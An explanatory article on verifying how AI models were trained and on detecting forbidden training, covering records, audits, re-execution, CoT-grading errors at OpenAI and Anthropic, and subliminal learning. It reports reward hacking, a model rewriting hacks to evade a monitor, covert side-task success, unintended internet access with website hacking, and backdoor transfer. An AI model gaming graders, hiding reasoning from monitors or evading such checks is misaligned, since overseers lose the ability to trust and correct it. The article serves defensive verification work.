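# Verifying how an AI model was trained and detecting capability gains from restricted training

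## What has to be verified, and who checks whom

Verifying AI training means using evidence, and not only the developer's word, to establish how a model was trained. It matters wherever a rule covers how a model is made as well as how it behaves. Training is restricted when a law, an agreement, a licence or the developer's own policy forbids or limits it because of its scale, its data, its reward signal or the model it copies from. A related problem is determining whether restricted training contributed to a model's capabilities.

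A finished model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and nobody can read the training off them the way a programmer reads source code. Watching the data centre from outside also reveals little, because training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, as Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Documents help only as far as one trusts whoever wrote them. Aguirre and Millet (2024) noted in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that even a developer who publishes code, data and weights together has not proved that the code and data produced the weights, because two runs of the same training can end in different weights.

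### The stages of training and the records they leave

In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. After each batch, a program called the optimizer shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The final weights depend on the text and its order, on settings such as the size of each shift, and on the random seed, the number from which the computer derives its "random" choices. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, ideally with the optimizer's internal state, from which training can resume. Such a record can be very exact. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran a late phase of the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with some of the data swapped. Because the institute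 had published the configuration and the starting checkpoint with its optimizer state, the researchers could feed in 576 data files in the order that seed 42 gives and change little in the configuration besides file paths, run names and how often to save.

Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions with good answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked. It leaves the same sort of record as pretraining, but it starts from the weights an earlier run produced, so tracing the model's whole history requires the records of every run. Fine-tuning can have a small physical footprint. In *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting training data, one fine-tuning run on a model with 7 billion weights used eight chips.

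Reinforcement learning (RL) is different because much of its data is generated during the run. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and the optimizer makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A useful record therefore has to include the problems, the attempts, their scores and the exact version of the grader. A list of problems is not enough, because a problem can be in the dataset without teaching the model anything. The RL run in *WildTrace*, for example, made eight attempts per prompt and compared each score with the rest of the group. If all eight scored the same, the prompt gave no learning signal. The researchers kept a separate log of the prompts that did give one.

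Shavit calls the full record of a training run its training transcript, T = {M, D, W}. M is the settings, including the seed, D is the sequence of data, and W is the information produced during the run, such as checkpoints. Few developers publish anything close to this, and most "open" models come with only their final weights. The *Olmo 3* (2025) release, from the same institute as OLMo 2, is an exception and includes data, code and checkpoints for every stage.

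### Four kinds of restriction

A cap on computation is the easiest rule to write down. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a thousand of them would need roughly twelve days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice because no run keeps its chips fully busy. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

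According to *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, a second-hand account of Wall Street Journal reporting by the Kyrgyz outlet 24.KG, developers in China must check their training sets so that at least 96% of the content counts as safe. Unsafe content includes material on subverting state power. The same regulation requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of prompts likely to provoke unwanted responses. Anyone with access to the chatbot can measure its refusal rate, but checking the share of safe content requires access to the training set.

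A restriction on the reward signal is less obvious to an outsider. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring this text among the company's layers of defence. If the grader in RL also scores the CoT, training will favour reasoning that the grader rates highly, which could teach a model to leave out exactly what a monitor looks for. A rule against scoring the CoT is meant to prevent this, but a developer can break it by accident. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, lists "monitorable chains of thought" first among its sample rules.

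The last kind forbids training on a particular source, such as the outputs of another model, which is called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that distillation is not illegal, but that OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models and Anthropic's terms are similar. The article describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples.

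### Four questions that need different evidence

Suppose a developer reports one training run and claims that it followed the rules. The run may not have happened as described. Even if the description is accurate, the run may have broken a rule that the inspector failed to apply properly. There may also have been another run that nobody reported. If every run is disclosed, people may still disagree about whether the restricted training gave the model a particular ability.

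*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework that covers all of this except the cause of an ability. It divides the check on declared work into whether the declarations are accurate and whether the work complies, and the search for undeclared work into known data centres and hidden ones. The reasoning is that if every declared use of computing power complies and no undeclared use exists, then every use complies. A system of checks is therefore roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a sensible cheat goes where discovery is least likely.

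Three kinds of evidence in the table below need explaining. Re-execution means rerunning a sample of the recorded computation to check whether it gives the recorded result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. A counterfactual run repeats the training with one ingredient removed and everything else kept the same.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it most | What it leaves open |
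|---|---|---|
| Did the declared run happen as described? | Training transcript, re-execution, zero-knowledge proofs, logs from secure hardware | Whether the run broke a rule |
| Did it comply? | Inspection of data, settings, grader and total FLOP; behavioural tests where the rule concerns abilities | Whether other runs took place |
| Was there any other run? | Chip counts, power and network measurements, whistleblowers, traces in the finished model | Often, what the other run was for |
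| Did restricted training cause a given ability? | Counterfactual runs, comparison with the earlier trend | Whether a small-scale result holds at full scale |

An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies how far an electricity meter can limit hidden computation. It has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter alone cannot confirm that. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares two detectors that read the current flowing into a chip. One tests whether the activity matches declared work, and the other tests whether it looks like training. On undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the matching test was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the training detector did not go off. Both detectors were right, but an inspector who took the alarm as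 proof of secret training would have been wrong.

Verification also depends on the scale of training. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because checks on anything smaller would intrude on ordinary computing. That limit suits a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP but works poorly for distillation, since further training on 10,750 examples would fall within the margin of error of any chip count. To detect it, an inspector would have to rely on records, staff or traces in the model.

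Two sides can agree on which training runs took place and still disagree about what caused a capability gain. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A controlled comparison would help, and the OLMo 2 study shows one way to run it. At each position in the data, the training program read either the original passage or a substitute, and the altered model and its control then went through later training with the same settings. The study looked for traces of training data rather than abilities, but the same design could test for abilities, though a full counterfactual run costs about as much as the original.

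### Prover, verifier and three levels of distrust

In computer security terms, the prover makes a claim about how it trained a model, and the verifier checks that claim. What counts as good evidence depends on how much the verifier distrusts the prover, and sometimes on how much the prover distrusts the verifier.

A developer checking its own training is both the verifier and the party being verified. Nobody is forging anything, and the verifier can open every file. The likely faults are gaps in the logs, a misconfigured grader, or the unplanned changes that Aguirre and Millet expect in experimental systems. Ordinary record-keeping can address much of this.

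An auditor checking a company has to consider that the company may have a motive to falsify its training records, and that it has trade secrets to protect. The law helps the auditor, because regulators can require companies to keep records and can punish those they catch breaking the rules. Shavit adds that refusing to cooperate would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit. One simple safeguard is a commitment, in which the company hands over a cryptographic hash during the training run. The hash is a short code that fixes the record without revealing it. If the company later alters the record, the hash no longer matches, but a match doesn't prove that the original record was true.

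Verification between rival states has to work with very little trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, with some of the best hackers in the world. The verifier is a similar alliance that would like to steal the prover's weights and code. The draft treats any processor that the relying party did not make domestically as untrustworthy, even after inspection. A hash that satisfies an auditor may therefore be worthless to a foreign ministry, which may not trust the processor that computed it. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive checks between rivals. Under those treaties, Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty about American ones.

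### Why cheating need not be impossible

Making every violation physically impossible is probably hopeless, so most proposals aim to detect violations with some probability, an idea they borrow from cryptography. Earlier cryptographic work had assumed that parties either follow the protocol but try to learn private information, or are malicious and will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added an intermediate type, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but not to be caught. Under their definition, cheating may succeed, but the honest side detects an attempt with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two sealed copies of a computation and the other opens one at random, which gives ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

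The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the gain from cheating and the penalty for it. Suppose a secret training run is worth $100 million to a company, and discovery would wipe out that gain and bring $300 million in penalties. A 20% chance of detection leaves an expected profit of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = $20 million. At 30%, the company expects to lose $20 million (70 − 90). *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on fraud in supply chains, gives the general condition for deterrence: with gain g and detection probability p, the penalty must exceed g × (1 − p)/p.

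With AI models, a violator may well keep the gain after being caught because, as Shavit notes, weights can be copied undetectably once they exist. Only the penalty then deters violations, so the simpler condition in the *System overview* draft applies: the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. In the example, a 30% chance of detection is no longer enough, since 0.3 × 300 is only 90 and the gain is 100. The chance has to be above one third.

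A cheating prover that faces five independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching it, gets caught about 67% of the time. Sampling a small part of the evidence can therefore be enough to deter cheating, provided the prover weighs financial gains and losses rationally and someone will actually impose the penalty. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from one secret training run may face no penalty large enough to deter it. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, so a developer checking itself needs to examine as much of the evidence as it can.

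A hash can fail to match because of tampering, or because of a flipped bit or a bug in the checking software. If the verifier's system flags 40% of violations but the prover can explain away half of those alarms as malfunctions, the effective detection rate is 20%. Treating every mismatch as a violation is no better, because false accusations would soon wreck the agreement. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical false alarms, and having both parties agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or intent.

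## Inspecting training records, reward signals and data

The easiest way to check a training run is to read the files it produced. Developers need most of these files anyway, to restart a run after a hardware failure or to work out why a model behaves oddly. In 2026 OpenAI searched its old records and found that it had broken its own rule on reward signals when training several released models, and Anthropic disclosed similar mistakes. Both cases show that records can reveal training mistakes, but that the mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time if nobody checks.

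### What each kind of file can reveal

A run's configuration file lists the size of the model, the number of training steps, the amount of text in each step, the datasets, the starting checkpoint and, in reinforcement learning, the graders. An inspector can use it to check a claim about how much computing power the run used. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations (FLOP) per weight per token (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Training a model with 7 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹² ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and a run of that size would need approval and monitoring under the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than this formula gives, because the model also has to generate its attempts, at about two operations per weight per token, including attempts that the training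 program then discards.

The configuration names a grader, but the code determines what text that grader receives. Version-control software records each change to the code, with its date and author. An inspector who finds a fault can use this history to find the day it entered the code, and can then list every run that used the faulty code if each run's logs include the code version.

A data manifest lists the files used in a training run, with their sources, sizes and hashes. It can expose a forbidden source, such as a folder of another company's model outputs, but it doesn't show what the model learned from each file. A news item carried by the trading platform Webull describes a bug in the training data for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that taught the model some of the undesirable behaviours it was supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught the problem during training. A list of file names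 could easily have looked the same with or without the bug, so the inspector also needs the settings that determine which parts of each file the model learns to imitate.

Loss curves plot how badly the model predicts its training text over time. They normally fall smoothly, so a sudden drop or spike needs an explanation, such as a restart or new data. Reward curves plot the model's average score during RL. If the reward climbs steeply while separate tests of the same skill stay flat, the model has probably found a way to score without doing the task (reward hacking). Because both curves are averages, a fault that affects a few per cent of attempts may not show up in either.

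To see such a fault, the inspector has to read individual attempts and the exact text the grader received. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company does this at scale. Before training, Anthropic checked the RL environments (tasks together with the code that scores them) for possible reward hacks and for prompts that did not match what the code rewarded. The check found many faults but missed some, and Anthropic has not measured how effective it is. During training, a monitoring system read the attempts.

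Anthropic tested a key component of that monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of the hacks often enough to rate them a severe problem. It was unreliable when the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check, and it struggled with a case where the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. A reader who doesn't know what the grader checks could mistake either for ordinary work, so an inspector should read the attempts alongside the grader's code. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the attempts to make the hacks harder to spot. After a single rewrite, every hack was still rated severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and revise over as many as ten rounds, about 40% of the hacks were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers the ten-round test unrealistically hard because it never trains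 a model against the monitor. An inspector who relies on such a monitor has to make sure that the developer never does so.

Finally, checkpoint lineage records which saved model each run started from, and it should also record which models wrote any of the training data. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. According to Anthropic, the chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore hide the chain of thought from every grader in its latest run and still pass on the effects of having scored it in models trained years before.

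### OpenAI's scan of its past runs

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought from affecting the reward. In May 2026, it disclosed that graders in some of its RL runs had nevertheless had access to the chain of thought. The company had built a system to detect such exposure automatically, and found these cases by running it on past training runs.

A forum summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models, and mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The samples involved were a relatively small fraction of each model's training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood, an AI safety research group, read a draft of OpenAI's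 disclosure, and OpenAI added information in response to Redwood's questions.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect, and it offered two main arguments. For one, it compared a grader that could read the chain of thought with a grader that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different instructions. Any effect of the chain of thought on the scores was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording a prompt.

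The other argument concerned the trained models, whose scores on OpenAI's monitorability measure stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The score measures roughly how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing, and OpenAI has published some of the datasets and code behind it. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score again showed no effect. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is a before-and-after comparison without a control. The score would also look constant if the grading had held it down when it would otherwise have risen.

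Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models. His remaining doubt is about scale. He suggested that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect from reading the chain of thought. If 1% of the scores changed in 1.5% of the attempts, that is 0.015% of the run. Redwood guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens, and 0.015% of that is 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the chain of thought influenced the reward. This plausibly exceeds the amount of RL in almost all the published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but keeps it confidential for commercial reasons.

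The calculation assumes that the effect of weak pressure is proportional to its strength and to the number of attempts. If the chain of thought accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward (measured by standard deviation), then N attempts should change the model's reasoning about as much as N/10,000 attempts in which only the chain of thought affects the reward. Redwood Research expects this from simple theory when each training step is small, and knows of no strong evidence against it, but says that the companies' RL teams probably know much more.

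A very selective effect would be even harder to detect. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. This would be 15 attempts in every million across the run (Redwood's post gives ten times as many, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share why. The reviewer thinks there is about a 3% chance that the training led the models to suppress mentions of such goals or other concerning things. Even then, he thinks the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, and the loss would mainly be of evidence about the model's goals.

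OpenAI tried to find out how much exposure to chain-of-thought grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. It ran several experiments that deliberately graded the chain of thought, all but one with more affected samples than any of the released models had. The properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties, but asked for experiments on rare habits, such as admitting to a bad motive, which might change at a different speed.

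The public evidence is enough for a reader who trusts that OpenAI left out nothing important. Redwood Research calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes the company selected evidence to make its case, and an auditor would have to start closer to that assumption. It would help a good deal to know the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the chain of thought, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training.

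### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure a month earlier, in its April report on Mythos Preview. It said a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected only three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

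Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Yet in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card of a later model, Opus 4.5, to clarify that it had "continued" its practice of not training on the chain of thought. None of these disclosures lists Opus 4.5 as affected. But an inspector still needs a count of what the graders actually received, because a company's statement about its practice describes only what it intends to do.

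Anthropic does not know whether the 8% exposure changed how Mythos Preview reasons. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did as well as before, so the original wording held no useful hidden information. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate in cases with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. That rise is hard to attribute to the exposure by comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview is much more capable and Opus 4.6 had the same fault.

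Redwood Research estimates that someone who knew the chain of thought should not appear in the grader inputs would likely have spotted the error within a few hours by reading 100 random inputs. The probability that a random sample of n inputs includes at least one with the error is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share of all inputs that contain it.

| Share of attempts exposed | Case | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
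|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | Earlier error in Opus 4.6 (upper limit) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Random sampling therefore finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Sampling each environment separately works better, because a fault in one environment's scoring code is likely to affect most of the attempts made there, even if they are a tiny share of the whole run. Redwood Research also suggests looking harder at influential stages, such as the end of training, and proposes a test that needs no human reader. A program takes a recorded attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the chain of thought is affecting the reward. Redwood thought a couple of person-weeks would be enough to set up a reasonably reliable process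 for catching faulty environments before training.

The problem continued after the April disclosure. Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Webull, the report gives the exposure as at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes new controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1%. To confirm that target by reading, an inspector would need about 3,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case if the rate were 0.1%.

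Outsiders were unlikely to find any of this without the training records. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe bad intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI's scan later found cases at OpenAI too.

### Searching, filtering and sampling the data

Rules about data are harder to check by reading because there is so much data. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 20,000 years to get through 4 trillion tokens. Inspectors have to search the data by computer, score it with a classifier, or read a sample.

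Searching training data works when the inspector knows what to look for. Some publishers of test questions put a canary string in their files, a sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Anthropic uses these strings to keep public alignment tests out of its training data. An inspector who finds one in a training set knows that it includes a file discussing or containing the test. Not finding one is weaker evidence that the test was kept out, because someone may have copied the questions without the string. Searching for long runs of matching words can find copied text but not translated text, so a search for o1's original answers would have missed the translated ones in the Shanghai project.

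A classifier can score every document for a forbidden subject, but if forbidden documents are rare, most of those it flags may be false positives. If 10 documents in every million are forbidden, and the classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,010 documents per million, of which fewer than 10 will be real violations. People then have to review the flagged documents, or a sample of them. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says that it filters its training data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful content. To verify such claims, an inspector would want the classifiers' error rates and a random sample of the documents they let through.

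Sampling works well for checking rules about proportions. To check the Chinese requirement that 96% of a training set be safe, an inspector could read 1,000 random documents and estimate the share to within about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the set. A ban on a source is harder to check this way. If the 10,750 examples from the Shanghai project were mixed into ten million others, a sample of 1,000 would have about a two in three chance of including at least one, and the inspector would still have to recognise it.

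### Clean-looking data that carries a trait

All of these methods rely on the forbidden thing being visible in the text, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it may not be. In an effect they called subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal. A human inspector reading all of this training data would have seen only numbers. After training,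 they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. In the strongest result under the student's standard system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If the teacher's trait has shifted its weights by a small amount d, its outputs on a given text differ from the student's by about J·d, where J describes how sensitive each output is to each weight. When the student takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and d is η|Jd|², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, including lists of numbers,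 therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was. If the two models start from different weights, a single J no longer describes both, and this guarantee no longer holds.

Researchers disagree about how much this should worry an inspector. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. The effect was weak when the correction was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context, as the student's preference for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt it had seen in training.

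Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all 160 million weights of a small model. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, pretraining data and even architectures. With the same small model as teacher and student, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and among those the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, the share fell to 19% and the median increase to 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that liked tigers chose tigers 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%.

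Together, these results point to a shared base model as the main risk factor. Lineage records would reveal a shared base even where the data would not. These records should also cover the teacher's own training, because Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on where their training documents had stated those preferences.

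*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the experiment from harmless animal preferences to abilities. The teacher learned an arbitrary mapping from 50,000 examples, a skill that the student lacked. The student acquired some of the skill from the teacher's output, even after the researchers had removed everything related to the task. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can pass between models in the same way. A developer could therefore remove a forbidden subject from its training data and still pass on some of the ability, if a related model that has the ability wrote the data. So far the evidence for this comes from an artificial task, and a complex skill such as designing a pathogen may not transfer as easily.

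Statistical tests may detect signals that readers miss. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher used each number, then built new lists with the same frequencies but otherwise random numbers. In their Pythia models, these lists kept 40 to 92% of the effect, so much of the signal lay in the frequencies. In OLMo models, they kept only 5 to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that traced most of the transfer to a small set of tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Masking these tokens during training mostly removed the effect. To find them, an inspector needs a second teacher with a different trait for comparison, and may not have one.

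Prevention is similarly limited because existing methods generally require knowing which trait to look for, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out in proposing a way to discover traits without that knowledge. Even correctly guessing the teacher's trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits also became stronger in the student, sometimes more than the teacher's own trait did. Passing the data through several generations of models does not solve the problem either, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in its successors. For now, the most practical safeguard is to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and what that model had learned from.

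### Whether the records are true and complete

Everything above assumes that the files are genuine and complete. A dishonest developer could write a configuration file for a run that never took place and make up a plausible loss curve for it. Cross-checks make this harder. The number of steps times the amount of text per step should equal the amount of text in the manifest, the dates in the code history should fit the dates of the checkpoints, and the computing time should match what the chips could have delivered. A careful forger can still make these records agree, because they all come from the developer.

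Missing records can hide violations even when the developer is honest. If a company never saved what its graders received, a scan of its old runs will find no violations, whether or not any occurred. An inspector should therefore ask what share of the runs the scan could cover before asking how many faults it found. Outside readers also lack the material that companies remove before publishing. Anthropic redacted parts of its April report that could help with misuse or reveal trade secrets, gave the full text to an internal review team, and said that some external reviewers would receive it too.

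Records are also useful only if someone reads them. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old logs.

Even a commitment doesn't rule out a record that was false from the start. The verifier has to rerun part of the computation to check whether the recorded data and settings produced the next checkpoint.

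## Re-running parts of a training run to check the record

Each training step depends only on the current weights, the optimizer's state, the settings and the next batch of data, so a verifier can start a re-run from any saved checkpoint. A few hundred short re-runs can test the record of several months of training, as long as the developer cannot predict which parts the verifier will choose.

### The protocol step by step

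Published schemes differ in detail, but most work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the prover commits to the code, the settings, the random seed and the data in the order the model will read them.
2. During training, the prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals, with the optimizer's state, and commits to each one.
3. Once all the commitments are in, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The prover hands over both checkpoints and the data used between them, and the verifier checks that they match the hashes.
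4. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and re-runs the segment.
5. The verifier measures the distance between the weights it obtained and the recorded ones, usually by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the distance is within an agreed tolerance, the segment passes.

The segments to re-run have to be chosen at random after the commitments are made. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, in which the segments are selected only after the provider has committed to its results. A provider that knew the selection earlier would need to run only those segments properly.

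The prover can arrange thousands of checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash combines the two below it, and hand over only the top hash, which fixes every checkpoint. The hashes show only whether anyone has altered the record since the prover handed over that hash, so the verifier still has to re-run some of the computation. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) warns of the same limit in its own ledger of training steps.

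The first and last checkpoints in the record need separate checks. The first must be either random weights or a model with a verified record, and the last must be the model in question. Whoever does the re-run handles the developer's weights and data, so developers will want it done on machines that leak neither.

### How many segments to check

The formula for finding exposed grader inputs by random sampling also applies to false segments: with a share f of them and k checks, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 1% false segments and 300 checks, this is about 95%. With 0.1% false segments, it falls to about 26%. In a run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3% of the training, but finding rarer violations costs much more:

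| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | about 300 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | 95% |

The last two columns assume that the verifier never picks the same segment twice. A 26% chance of detection can still deter a prover if the penalty is about four times the gain, but a 3% chance would require a penalty more than 30 times the gain.

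A developer that falsifies a tenth of its record has a 95% chance of being caught after 29 checks, but a short forbidden fine-tuning stage hidden in a long run is much harder to find. The Shanghai project trained on 10,750 examples derived from o1's answers, which would total about 54 million tokens even at 5,000 tokens each. If a run of 4 trillion tokens is divided into 10,000 segments, each segment covers 400 million tokens, so the whole forbidden dataset would fit into one.

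As with grader inputs, the remedy is to sample each stage of training separately. Repeating a fine-tuning stage of 54 million tokens on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than 40 minutes for one H100 at its theoretical peak. A verifier can therefore repeat the whole stage, and should also always check the segments just before release and at the boundaries between stages. If the developer left the stage out of the record, the released weights would not match the last recorded checkpoint, and comparing their hashes would reveal the mismatch. These checks would not detect a copy of the model that the developer fine-tuned in an undeclared run and never showed to anyone.

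A developer could also record the forbidden stage truthfully. Every segment would then pass, and the inspector would find the violation by reading the data.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed re-execution in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) for a different purpose, settling who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights, but only the real trainer should have the checkpoints that led to them. The method was also meant for developers who spread their training over machines they don't trust. In both cases, the trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step, and hashes of that data.

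The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover claims they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) to compare each layer with the distribution the prover says it used. Jia and colleagues report on a poster about the method that fewer than ten training steps pushed the test's p-value below 0.01, so the test should detect a model that had already had some training. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, and so on back to random weights. The chances of passing multiply along this chain, so if each honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of five passes about 95% of the time.

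To save computation, the verifier re-runs only the parts of training that produced the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that legitimate changes tend to be small and that a forger's shortcuts would produce large ones. They also argued that forging a proof by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as training the model.

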